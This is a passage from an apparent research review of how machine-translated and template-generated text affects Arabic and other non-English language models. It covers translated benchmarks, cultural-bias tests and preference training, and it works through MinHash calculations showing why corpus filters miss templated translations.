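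- The model forgot less of its English. Models that learn a new language often lose ability in the old one, and translated text reduced this loss.

The team believes that translations help a model connect what it knows in the two languages. There is reasonable evidence that they help it retain English, but only weak evidence that they improve its Arabic. The team chose the proportions of Arabic and English by trying six mixtures and measuring the results with MMLU, an English exam, and an Arabic translation of it. A mixture chosen this way might not be the best one for writing a letter in Arabic or answering a question about Egyptian law.

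More recent Arabic models have relied more heavily on translated text. The main training mixture for Jais 3 contained more than twice as much translated and synthetic text as natural Arabic web text and literature. Natural Arabic was scarce for both the Jais 3 team and Bari and colleagues. Bari and colleagues had 4 trillion tokens of medium- to high-quality English, about 15 times as much as their natural Arabic.

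### Why the results differ from those of other experiments

Replacing native text with translations made models worse in Kunz's experiment but better in the one by Wang and colleagues. The most likely reason is the choice of source pages. Kunz's translations came from ordinary web pages, whose content did little to make up for the translations' errors and unnatural phrasing, whereas Wang and colleagues translated educational pages.

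Suppose that training on educational pages instead of ordinary ones raises a model's score on some test by 4 points, and that translating the pages lowers it by 2. A model trained on translated educational pages would then score 2 points higher than one trained on untranslated ordinary pages, even though translating the ordinary pages would lower the score by 2. The real sizes of these effects are unknown and would vary with the language, the translation software and the test.

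The amount of native text also matters. For later training, the TransWebLLM team wanted a similar number of native tokens in each language. It could sample enough text in Arabic and French, but in Swahili and Welsh it had to repeat documents even after using everything in its chosen collections. When native text is this scarce, even mediocre translations can be useful, as Velasco and Roque found in Tamil.

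The template articles in the Egyptian Wikipedia have neither advantage. Their source was a database of names, dates and coordinates, which contains no explanations, and native Egyptian Arabic was available from social media and forums. The good results for translated lessons are therefore not a reason to keep the template articles. They also don't support translating randomly chosen English web pages.

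### Tests that are translations themselves

Many Arabic tests are translations of English ones. AlOtaibi and colleagues list eleven, including Arabic versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. All four Arabic tests in TransWebLLM's main results also derive from English tests. Such tests could favour a model trained on translations in several ways.

The translated training text and the translated test cover similar subjects. Like the invented American lesson on percentages, a translated test may well include a question about tips, whereas an exam written in Cairo is more likely to include one about zakat. The wording may be similar too, since both the training text and the test follow English sentence structure. Some web pages also contain the English test questions with their answers, and if the source corpus includes such a page, its translation gives the model the answers in Arabic.

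Tests in Indonesian allow a rough check. XCOPA is adapted from an English test, while native speakers wrote COPAL-ID from scratch, with references to local life. In both, the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, so guessing yields 50%. The COPAL-ID scores below are for its standard Indonesian version.

| Model | XCOPA (from English) | COPAL-ID (native) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
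| Sailor2 | 70.67 | 66.37 | −4.3 |
| Sailor | 70.07 | 65.47 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 69.93 | 61.18 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3 | 65.67 | 56.71 | −9.0 |
| TransWebLLM | 60.87 | 49.55 | −11.3 |

Every model did worse on the native test, but TransWebLLM's score fell the most, to the level of guessing. The two Sailor models, which their developers built for South-East Asian languages, dropped the least. The native test suggests that the everyday reasoning TransWebLLM showed in Indonesian on XCOPA doesn't extend to everyday events in Indonesia. The comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliar customs and how much to the native test's more natural language.

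TransWebLLM scored higher than CroissantLLM, a French and English model, on French tests that mostly came from English (46.57 to 45.17), but lower on tests of French grammar and vocabulary (65.13 to 78.99). Further training on a mixture that included native web text narrowed the gap in grammar and vocabulary.

Doshi and colleagues' Hindi results follow a similar pattern. Their model trained on filtered translations scored higher than the native model on an inference test translated from English (74.75 to 73.61) but lower on classifying Hindi film reviews (69.03 to 72.58). There were only a few tests of each kind, so the pattern could also reflect differences between the tasks.

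However, the largest gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment was on FQuAD, whose questions and passages were originally written in French, so the benefit of translated lessons is not just a product of translated tests. Translated lessons seem to help a model find and use information in native text, even if they don't teach it to write like a native speaker.

#### The corrected Arabic MMLU

Translated tests can also contain mistakes. MMLU has thousands of English multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to law, some with wrong or ambiguous answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Arabic translation preserved those faults and added new ones. The translation is also easy to mistake for a native Arabic test. AlOtaibi and colleagues describe it in one passage as native Arabic content from regional school curricula, and later explain that it is a translation.

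The team corrected the test in three stages. A program first matched each Arabic question to its English original. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, then checked the translation. In a sample of ten subjects, it approved an average of about 84% of the questions, from 74% in anatomy to 96% in virology. Finally, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for unclear questions and wrong answers. The test shrank from 14,042 questions to 6,804.

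This doesn't mean that half of the questions were bad. To check the method, the team planted errors in questions from two subjects thought to be nearly error-free. GPT-4o caught 89 of the 95 planted errors but also flagged 35 of the 93 unaltered questions. At that rate, it would discard more than a third of the good questions in the whole test.

The table shows how five models from 2023 and 2024 scored before and after the correction. The last column gives their scores on Arabic Exams, a set of roughly 500 school exam questions written in Arabic.

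| Model | Arabic MMLU, original | Arabic MMLU, corrected | Arabic Exams (native) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (7B) | 54.76 | 68.71 | 50.84 |
| ALLaM-Instruct (7B) | 52.33 | 66.56 | 54.00 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 44.11 | 53.90 | 43.20 |
| Jais-chat (13B) | 39.96 | 48.77 | 43.58 |
| Jais, without fine-tuning (13B) | 28.51 | 23.10 | 26.63 |

The better models gained 9 to 14 points. Bad translations may have caused the earlier scores to understate their ability, but the method of correction could also have raised the scores. A language model is likely to flag a question as faulty when its answer differs from the official one, so the remaining questions will tend to be ones that language models answer correctly.

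Correcting the translated test didn't change the ranking of these five models, but switching to the native exam did. Of the two models built for Arabic, ALLaM scored below Qwen2.5 and Jais-chat below Llama 3 on both versions of the translated test, but each scored above that same rival on the native exam. The differences on the native exam are small for a test of this length, especially the 0.4 points between Jais-chat and Llama 3. Still, half of ALLaM's Arabic training text was translated, and this evidently didn't prevent it from doing well on questions written in Arabic.

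A translated test favors models with a lot of English knowledge, even if the translation has no mistakes. For example, the questions in MMLU's professional law section would still be about American law in a perfect Arabic translation.

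## Whether translated text makes outputs fit the culture less well

Alshahrani and colleagues warned that the Egyptian Wikipedia's template-translated articles could lead models to produce culturally misaligned outputs, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to train matched models, one on native Arabic and one on translated Arabic, and ask both about Egyptian life. In the nearest experiment, an Indonesian model trained on translated lessons improved on a test of local life after its developers added ordinary web pages. The evidence for Arabic comes from studies of corpora and already trained models, and much of it could be explained in other ways.

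### Western names in Arabic corpora

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a test called CAMeL from 628 Arabic prompts and 20,368 names of things such as people, dishes, drinks, clothes and towns, each linked to either Arab or Western culture. The prompts are tweets with one name blanked out. In 250 of them, the context calls for something Arab, as when the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says "today I made ____". The other 378 are neutral.

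The team's Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the model finds the Western name more probable. For a prompt with N Arab and M Western candidates:

Score = 100 × (pairs in which the Western name is more probable) / (N × M)

Suppose the prompt is "My grandmother in Amman made us ____", and a model gives mansaf a probability of 4%, maqluba 1%, lasagne 2% and steak 0.5%. Of the four pairs of an Arab and a Western dish, the Western dish is more likely only for lasagne and maqluba, so the score is 25%. A good model should score close to 0% on prompts with an Arab context. A model that ignores the context and has no preference would score about 50%.

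| Model | Arab context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 large (Arabic only) | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| ARBERT (Arabic only) | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| Jais (Arabic and English) | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM (46 languages) | 63.5% | 61.7% |

These models are now old, but their scores show two different problems. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM preferred Western names. The two Arabic-only models slightly preferred Arab names, but an Arab context hardly changed their choices. Naous and colleagues describe both problems as Western bias.

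The scoring method may add to the apparent bias. If a tokenizer splits a name into pieces, the score uses the average probability of the pieces. Later pieces are often easy to guess from earlier ones, as "gna" is after "lasa", so averaging could favour foreign names that are split.

To test whether the training text was responsible, the team fitted a 4-gram model to each of six Arabic corpora. A 4-gram model predicts a word from the previous three by counting how often that sequence occurs in the corpus, so its preferences come directly from the text. Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western-leaning score. Next came a collection of 3.5 million news articles, almost half of them from international or foreign outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and then Arabic pages from Common Crawl. The least Western-leaning were 60 million tweets and two collections of local news, one from a Lebanese newspaper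 and the other from ten outlets in eight Arab countries.

Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's position mainly to its many articles on Western subjects. They suggest machine translation as an explanation for the web pages' position, citing the study by Thompson and colleagues as evidence that much of the web is machine-translated. This claim overstates the study's main figure, which covered only sentences that had a translation.

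Subject matter alone could explain the whole ranking. An article about Ohio contains American names whether a Moroccan student wrote it in Arabic or software translated it. Such articles can enter a corpus through translation, but the 4-gram test doesn't show which ones did. The team also used the main Arabic Wikipedia, not the Egyptian edition, where mass translation is much better documented.

Two features of the test may have favoured the tweets. The prompts were also tweets, so they resemble the Twitter corpus in style, and the team found many of them by searching for Arab names. The 4-gram models also gave zero probability to any sequence they had never seen. When both names in a comparison have zero probability, the formula counts the tie as no preference for the Western one. Small corpora would produce more ties, which could lower their scores.

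Models trained on tweets did not consistently score lower than related models. MARBERT, trained on tweets, scored 49.3%, compared with 46.4% for ARBERT. The Twitter version of AraBERT, another Arabic model, scored about one point higher than the standard version at the smaller size and 1.7 points lower at the larger size. The advice to train on tweets and local news is plausible, but these results provide little support for it.

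#### English-like sentences

The same team directly tested one trait of translationese, the overuse of pronouns. It removed the Arabic word for "I" from neutral prompts and compared the scores with and without it.

Of 21 models, 16 showed more Western bias with the pronoun than without it. The average difference was 0.4 points, and for 15 models the change in either direction was less than one point. The largest increase, 3.9 points for BLOOM, may be a mistake, because the paper gives BLOOM's score without pronouns as 61.68%, exactly its average on the unaltered neutral prompts in another table.

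The team takes the result as evidence that translated training text contributes to the bias. The evidence is weak because the experiment varied the prompts but not the training data. A model could link English-like Arabic with Western subjects because it had read translations, but the effect is so small that this would explain very little of a score near 50% or 60%.

### Arab names that are also ordinary words

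*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), by two of the same researchers, later found causes of the bias unrelated to translation. It expanded the test to 58,086 names and 367 contexts, each in both Arabic and English. In one task, a model reads a short text and must pick out the name of a place, person or dish. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

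| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Llama 3.3 was much worse at recognising Arab places than Western ones in Arabic, but the gap almost disappeared in English. English training text presumably has an even larger share of Western content than Arabic text does, so a surplus of Western content alone can't explain why the gap is bigger in Arabic.

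Part of the explanation is that many Arab names are also everyday words. The name of the dish maqluba also means "flipped", and Arabic has no capital letters to tell the two apart. The word "lasagne" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning. Naous and Xu tested the most common place names in each country. The largest models got nearly 90% of Arab places right if the name had no other meaning, but about 70% if it did. In countries where many place names are ordinary words, Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

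Other languages written in Arabic script cause similar confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab names that were common in Persian, Urdu and other such languages, especially names of places and dishes.

Tokenizers can make the problem worse. A tokenizer with a large Arabic vocabulary stores a frequent word as a single token, so "flipped" and the dish start out as the same token. Models did worst on names that were a single token. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has about 93,000 Arabic tokens. In a similar recognition test, it scored 60.5 for Arab places and 89.3 for Western ones.

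Naous and Xu did not measure how much of the training text was translated, so their results can't be used to calculate what percentage of the bias is left for translation to explain. For common place names, translation seems to have little left to explain, since accuracy on Arab names with only one meaning was close to accuracy on Western names.

When models had to fill a blank in a sentence about Arab life, they did better in English than in Arabic for most types of name, but had trouble with dishes and drinks in both languages. Double meanings in Arabic can't explain the errors in English. Models also often failed on Arab dishes and personal names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, and improved as the names became more frequent. Translated text may make such names rarer in pretraining data, for example if a translated article about Akron takes the place of a text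 that would have mentioned an Arab dish.

Recognising names is also a narrow test of cultural fit. A model could identify every Levantine dish and still fill its stories with American holidays. A corpus full of American subjects could explain that kind of error, but double meanings don't.

### Adding ordinary web pages to translated lessons

The strongest evidence about the effect of training text comes from *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*. Its model, TransWebLLM, was first trained only on English educational pages and their translations. The team then continued pretraining on about 90 billion tokens, half from the same educational material and half from ordinary web text in the model's ten languages. The web text came to about 4.5 billion tokens per language and made up less than 3% of the model's total training data.

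The team tested the model before and after this training on French grammar and vocabulary, and on COPAL-ID, the native Indonesian test. COPAL-ID has versions in standard Indonesian and in everyday Jakarta speech, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Before web text | After web text | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPAL-ID, standard Indonesian | 49.55% | 59.75% | 66.37% |
| COPAL-ID, Jakarta speech | 48.12% | 55.46% | 58.86% |
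| COPAL-ID, average | 48.84% | 57.61% | 62.62% |
| French grammar | 67.23% | 73.11% | 79.83% |
| French vocabulary | 63.03% | 76.47% | 78.99% |

The Indonesian improvement is too large to be chance. The scores correspond to 559 questions in each variety, and the model answered 57 more correctly in standard Indonesian. The French tests are smaller, apparently with 119 questions each. The model gained 16 correct answers in vocabulary but only seven in grammar, so the grammar improvement is less certain.

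The cause of the improvement is less clear. The web text was mostly native, but also more varied than the lessons. A page about a quarrel between neighbours or a bad bus journey can help with everyday reasoning in any language. The model also trained for longer, although another 90 billion tokens of lessons would probably have added little after 1.5 trillion.

The model also improved on XCOPA, a second Indonesian test that has the same format as COPAL-ID but comes from English. Its score rose 5.2 points, from 60.60% to 65.80%, compared with 10.2 points on COPAL-ID in standard Indonesian. Perhaps half of the COPAL-ID gain therefore came from better everyday reasoning, and the rest from local knowledge or more natural language. This split is approximate because a one-point gain may not represent the same progress on both tests.

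The team could have separated the effect of native origin from that of variety by training another copy of the model on ordinary English web pages translated into Indonesian. A score of 59% on COPAL-ID would have shown that variety was enough, while a score near 52% would have suggested that native origin mattered. The most likely result is a score in between, because ordinary English pages describe plenty of everyday life but few Indonesian customs.

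A later round of training added computer code, general questions with answers, and multiple-choice questions generated from English pages. The COPAL-ID average rose again, to 58.95%. None of the new material was about Indonesia, but the mixture still included the ordinary web text, so either the new material or the web text could have produced the small gain.

The team ran no cultural test in Arabic. Its four Arabic tests all derive from English ones, and the average score on them rose only from 39.30% to 39.82%. An improvement like the Indonesian one might not show up in those tests.

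### Detecting abuse in Indonesian

Velasco and Roque found a similar weakness in a practical task when they fine-tuned their Indonesian models to classify comments as hateful, rough or clean. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. This measure gives the three classes equal weight, so guessing yields about 33%.

| Pretraining text | 124M | 355M | 774M |
|---|---|---|---|
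| None | 41.3% | 41.8% | 41.0% |
| Translated | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.2% |
| Simplified and translated | 44.5% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Translated, then native | 47.6% | 49.5% | 48.3% |
| Native | 52.6% | 53.0% | 54.7% |

Pretraining on translations raised the score by 1 to 4 points over no pretraining, while native text raised it by 11 to 14. At all three sizes, the models trained on translations beat the native models at judging whether one Indonesian sentence follows from another, so they were not weak in general.

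A billion tokens of native text closed between a third and three fifths of the gap. The native models were trained on 4.3 billion, so more native text might have closed the rest.

Variety of vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this. The simplified translations had fewer distinct words than the ordinary ones, yet models trained on them scored slightly higher at all three sizes. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't suggest that a narrower vocabulary did harm.

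Velasco and Roque attribute the gap to cultural nuance. Whether a remark is an insult can depend on local politics, religion or a nickname that only Indonesians would recognise. Slang is another possible reason. Half of the translated corpus came from educational pages, which contain few insults, and translation software may turn English abuse into phrases no Indonesian would use. The fine-tuning examples were translations too, so every model had to learn about Indonesian abuse from American examples. The models pretrained on native text may have done better because that text contained the expressions Indonesians actually use.

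### Rewriting the training text

Developers can also rewrite poor training text instead of removing it. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, tried this with Arabic web text in four steps:

1. They removed duplicate documents.
2. GPT-4 rewrote 10,000 samples, following instructions to correct grammar and formatting, treat controversial subjects fairly, remove hateful or violent content, and keep the facts.
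3. They trained a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to imitate these rewrites.
4. The smaller model rewrote text from a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The team then continued pretraining two Llama 3 models, first on 100 billion tokens of mixed text and then on the rewritten Arabic. ACVA tests knowledge of Arab culture and values, AraTrust covers safety, ethics and truthfulness, and ArabicMMLU consists of exam questions. The scores are percentages.

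| Test | Llama 3 8B | After training | Llama 3 70B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACVA, cleaned version | 77.49 | 80.17 | 83.70 | 82.58 |
| ACVA, full version | 76.68 | 78.37 | 80.25 | 81.36 |
| AraTrust | 54.98 | 55.94 | 60.54 | 63.41 |
| ArabicMMLU | 45.78 | 50.17 | 65.51 | 66.56 |

The smaller model improved on both versions of the culture test. The larger one improved on the full version but got worse on the cleaned one. Rewriting may not have caused the gains, because the models had also trained on 100 billion tokens of other text, including ordinary Arabic.

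A separate experiment did isolate the effect of rewriting. Models trained on rewritten text gave more helpful and less harmful answers than models trained on the same amount of original text, and models trained on both did better still. The team tested the models on its own Arabic translations of English prompts designed to provoke offensive replies. The results show that rewriting can make a model safer, but they don't measure cultural fit.

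Naous and Xu included the chat version of the larger model, under the name AceGPT-v2, in their recognition test. In Arabic, it identified 88.6% of Arab dishes and 79.5% of Western ones, whereas Llama 3.3 did about equally well on both. It was also better than Llama 3.3 at recognising Arab women's names, but slightly worse on Arab places. Naous and Xu suggest its additional Arabic training may explain the better results. Again, the comparison can't separate the effect of rewritten text from that of ordinary Arabic text.

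Rewriting fixes some faults of translated text better than others. Software could correct the invented article that calls the baseball player Walter Pell a jug, and remove its needless pronouns. But the article would still be a short one about an American from Akron, because the model is instructed to keep the facts.

Rewriting native text could even make the cultural fit worse. Instructions to avoid controversy and religious taboos might remove arguments and jokes that are part of how people in a country write. The team reports that Llama 3 predicted the rewritten text more accurately and takes this as a sign of better fluency, but it could also mean that the text had become more generic. Comparing the names, idioms and dialect words in the two versions would help show which explanation is right.

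### Teaching preferences after pretraining

Another remedy is to leave the pretraining corpus unchanged and teach the finished model how people in a particular country behave. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose, ArabPref. It has 31,060 training examples for the 22 countries of the Arab League, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic. Each example contains a prompt, a response that fits the country's customs, and one that doesn't.

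The team mainly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other one. They also used the Arabic part of CARE, an earlier collection of human preferences from several cultures. They then tested the models on 992 multiple-choice questions in each language about which behaviour is appropriate in a given country. The questions covered combinations of country and topic that were not in the ArabPref training examples.

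| Model | Preference training | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (7B) | None | 49.6% | 39.4% |
| Jais (7B) | ArabPref | 52.6% | 40.2% |
| Jais (7B) | CARE | 51.0% | 45.6% |
| Jais (7B) | Both | 53.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | None | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ArabPref | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | CARE | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Both | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | None of these | 79.2% | 75.9% |
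| Qwen3.6-Plus | None of these | 80.5% | 76.5% |

ArabPref alone raised the Arabic scores by less than one point, which could be chance with 992 questions. For Jais, CARE alone worked better in Arabic than ArabPref or the two combined. Without any of this training, the larger commercial models did far better than either small model. Size helped among open models too, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 71.4% in Arabic.

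The Jais scores call for some caution because the paper's comparison of model sizes lists a Jais model of the same size at 49.2% in Arabic, almost ten points above the figure in the table. That difference is larger than any gain from the training, and may come from a different model version or a different way of asking the questions.

The models' written answers improved much more. GPT-4o rated their cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the average for Jais in Arabic rose from 3.40 to 4.24 after training on ArabPref with DPO. These ratings correlated fairly well with human ones (above 0.60). The contrast may arise because the models learned to write more considerately without learning many new customs. Politeness and mentions of local traditions may raise an answer's rating, but they don't help a model choose between the customs of Oman and those of Yemen.

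#### What later training can repair

The two Indonesian experiments show that later training can repair part of the damage if it includes enough native text. Both used at least a billion tokens per language, and their models still did worse than models with more exposure to Indonesian. Preference datasets are much smaller, and tens of thousands of examples can teach a model to choose among familiar behaviours but can hardly supply all the dishes, proverbs and local events missing from its corpus.

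ArabPref doesn't test this limit directly, because it doesn't compare models pretrained on translated and native text. A useful experiment would be to give Velasco and Roque's Indonesian models, pretrained on native and translated text, the same preference training and check whether the gap in detecting abuse remains.

Liang, Orel and colleagues trained one copy of each of three models on the English half of the preference data and another on the Arabic half. When answering in Arabic, the copies trained on English got slightly higher ratings for all three models (4.20 against 4.14 for Jais, for example). English sentences about Tunisian manners therefore seem to teach a model something it can use in Arabic. If so, translation isn't the main obstacle to cultural fit, and translated text about Tunisian culture could be more useful than native text about an unrelated subject.

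Native speakers' involvement did not guarantee better results either. When the team fine-tuned models on PALM, a collection of Arabic instructions and answers curated by native speakers, accuracy on the Arabic multiple-choice questions fell by 2.3 points for Jais and 0.7 for Qwen2.5. The format of the training examples may explain the drop, since PALM trains a model to write answers and the test requires it to choose among them.

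### Who defines Arab culture

These results depend on what each test counts as Arab. For CAMeL, two native Arabic-speaking undergraduates sorted thousands of the names into Arab, Western and other categories. They rarely disagreed, but the categories were broad. "Western" covered Europe and North America, and "Arab" covered every Arab country, so a model that suggests a Moroccan dish for a Kuwaiti family dinner gets full credit.

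ACVA comes from an earlier paper on the AceGPT models, and several of that paper's authors also worked on the rewriting experiment. They therefore tested their new models partly on their own definition of Arab culture and values. A test by an independent group would be more convincing, though the overlap doesn't make the scores wrong.

ArabPref defines culture by country and draws partly on travel blogs and embassies' advice to travellers. These are written for foreigners, so they are likely to emphasise greetings, dress and alcohol over what residents find funny or argue about. Google's Gemini turned the material into pairs of responses in English. Forty reviewers, nearly all living in their own countries, then checked the test items and rejected about 15% of the English candidates.

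The Arabic multiple-choice questions are themselves machine translations from English that native speakers corrected. They should contain few errors, but their subjects were originally chosen from English sources. COPAL-ID avoids this problem because Indonesians wrote it from scratch, although its everyday version reflects how people speak in Jakarta, not the whole country.

The same output can be judged a good or poor cultural fit depending on how fit is defined. CAMeL's annotators counted traditional garments such as the jellabiya as Arab and the hoodie as Western. In ArabPref, the preferred business dress is traditional for Yemen but conservative and Western in style for Egypt. A model that puts a Cairo accountant in a suit would therefore match ArabPref's preference for Egypt, although CAMeL's categories favour traditional dress.

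## How translated text is detected, and why ordinary filters miss it

Developers who build a corpus from the web filter out pages in the wrong language, broken or repetitive text, copies and spam. A fluent translation has none of these faults, so it usually passes. Researchers have built methods for finding translations, but each works only on some kinds of text, and the most recent tests leave out Arabic.

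### What the first filters do to a translated page

AlOtaibi and colleagues built an Arabic corpus from Common Crawl with a typical series of filters. They based it on the English pipeline that *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documented step by step. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same pipeline to more than 1,000 languages.

The first step is language identification. Since about mid-2018, Common Crawl has recorded up to three languages for each page. AlOtaibi and colleagues selected pages with Arabic among the three, then used a language detector called Lingua to confirm that Arabic was the main one. The FineWeb2 team used a different detector and set a minimum confidence score for each language. A page that translation software left half in English may fail this test, but a fluent Arabic translation should pass. It could even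 score higher than a native page that mixes dialect with MSA. A detector that distinguishes varieties of Arabic would relabel an MSA page from the Egyptian Wikipedia as MSA, but the page would stay in the dataset.

The next rules concern length and punctuation. One widely used set, from the English corpus C4, removes documents that are too short and lines that don't end in a punctuation mark. Other rules check average word length or require at least two very common words such as "the". Translation software keeps the original's sentences and paragraphs, so a translated page will usually pass these rules if the English page would have.

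A minimum length catches stubs, such as the invented article about the baseball player Walter Pell, which has 25 words and would fail a 50-word minimum. Such a minimum removed more than half of the Egyptian Wikipedia's articles when Alshahrani and colleagues extracted the text, but the astronomy phrases that recur more than 220,000 times all come from articles that passed it. A developer who downloads Wikipedia separately may also never filter it with the rules for web pages.

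The third step removes documents that contain too much repeated text. The program measures how much of a page consists of repeated word sequences, which are often found in spam and menus. This catches translations in which the software produced one phrase over and over. It doesn't catch templates, because their wording repeats across articles rather than within one. In the English version of the Pell article, no two-word sequence occurs twice.

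### Near-duplicates from one template

Removing near-duplicates is the step most likely to catch template articles. Pipelines commonly use MinHash for this, including the one in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a new corpus of European Portuguese.

MinHash starts by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

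J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. Instead, the program uses a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. FineWeb's pipeline repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one band. For two documents with similarity s, and b bands of r numbers, the chance of a match is:

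P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Suppose two 50-word articles come from one template and differ in five words, which are well apart from each other and from the ends. Each article has 46 five-word sequences. Each changed word belongs to five of them, so 25 sequences differ and 21 are the same. Together the articles have 46 + 46 − 21 = 71 different sequences, and their similarity is 21/71, or about 0.30. With FineWeb's settings:

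P = 1 − (1 − 0.296^8)^14 ≈ 0.0008

The chance of a match is therefore about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. A reader would see at once that the articles came from the same template, but the program almost never would. The result depends heavily on how many words differ:

| Words that differ | Sequences shared | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 51 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 2 | 36 of 56 | 0.64 | 34% |
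| 3 | 31 of 61 | 0.51 | 6% |
| 4 | 26 of 66 | 0.39 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 21 of 71 | 0.30 | 0.08% |

MinHash works well on the simplest templates. *MFAQ* (2021), which presents a collection of frequently asked questions from the web, gives the example of hotel pages that repeat the same answer about airport shuttles with only the hotel's name changed.

The figure for one pair understates how often an article finds a match in a large family, because each article has many others to match. The program also groups chains of matches, so if A matches B and B matches C, it keeps only one of the three. Even so, it can leave most of the family in the data. If the words that fill the blanks never repeat, two articles match only when all 8 numbers in a band come from the template's fixed text in both. The chance that all 8 come from the fixed text in a single article is (21/46)^8, or 0.19%, in each band, and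 about 2.6% across all 14. Out of 100,000 such articles, the program would remove about 2,600 on average. Real articles often share a country or a decade, so it would remove more than that, but it would probably still miss many.

Longer templates are easier to detect. If two 200-word articles differ by five words, their similarity is 0.77 and the chance of a match is 85%. Some of the Egyptian Wikipedia's astronomy articles contain whole definitions of technical terms, so MinHash might remove many of those articles and leave the shorter biographies.

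Deduplication can also miss translations. FineWeb2 looked for duplicates only within each language, so if software publishes an English article in 30 languages, one copy can remain in each.

Surviving deduplication also doesn't indicate quality. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots, then examined what remained of one from 2013. The remaining tenth contained more advertisements and keyword lists than the removed text, presumably because people copy good pages more often than bad ones.

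### Filters that can favour translated text

Many pipelines end with a quality classifier, a program trained on examples of good and bad text. AlOtaibi and colleagues built two kinds. For the first, a large language model graded 100,000 Arabic web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a smaller model to predict these grades and kept pages with a predicted grade of 2 or higher. This filter would probably reject the Pell article and keep a good American lesson on percentages translated into Arabic. That seems sensible, but the filter measures educational value, so it would treat a lesson originally written in Arabic the same way.

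The second kind learns from Wikipedia. The team trained three versions with fastText, a program that classifies documents by their words and short phrases. All three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, and two added other corpora. Such a classifier also learns from Wikipedia's templates. The main Arabic edition has nearly 39,000 copies of a phrase from a census template, so those words could raise a page's score. A classifier for Egyptian Arabic trained on the Egyptian edition would learn mostly from articles that two accounts produced.

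The best of the three classifiers agreed with human annotators on 47 of 52 pages. The one that used only Wikipedia as its examples of good text agreed on 28, barely better than guessing, though its examples of bad text were also different. The annotators judged how clear and well written each page was, so neither figure shows how the classifiers handle fluent translations.

Wikipedia can affect the simpler rules too. For some of FineWeb2's quality rules, Penedo and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly 10% of a language's Wikipedia articles would fail. The other 90% pass each of these rules, even in an edition that consists mostly of templates. Some editions contained so much English that English words got into the lists of common words for other languages, which the team had to correct. Wikipedia also supplies much of the text these rules filter. In 1,320 of the corpus's 1,868 combinations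 of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible.

Other filters keep text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts well. CC-100, an older multilingual corpus, contains web text that had low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. This kind of filtering may favour translated text, because Thompson and colleagues found that English sentences with translations in many languages had lower perplexity than other English sentences of similar length. They didn't measure the perplexity of the translations themselves. Translation errors may make those harder to predict, although translated text also tends to be more conventional than native text.

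Text generated from templates is the clearest example of what ordinary filters miss. A model trained on the Egyptian Wikipedia predicts template sentences very well, so a filter based on that model would rate them as excellent.

Perplexity filtering worked better for Doshi and colleagues because every document they filtered was a translation, so they only had to separate good translations from bad ones. The same filter can't pick out good translations mixed in with native pages.

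### The Egyptian Wikipedia Scanner

Alshahrani and colleagues built a classifier specifically to detect template translation and put it online as the Egyptian Wikipedia Scanner. A user enters an article's title, and the program labels the article "human-generated" or "template-translated" based on its text and its numbers of edits, editors, bytes, characters and words.

In the team's tests, several programs reached 100% accuracy with the number of edits alone, or with the number of editors alone. This is less impressive than it looks, because nobody read the articles to decide which ones were translations. The team assigned the labels by rule:

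| | Labelled "human-generated" | Labelled "template-translated" |
|---|---|---|
| Date of creation | Before December 2019 | December 2019 to December 2023 |
| Edits | More than 5 | Fewer than 5 |
| Editors | More than 3 | Fewer than 3 |
| Type of editor | At least 50% human | At least 50% bots |
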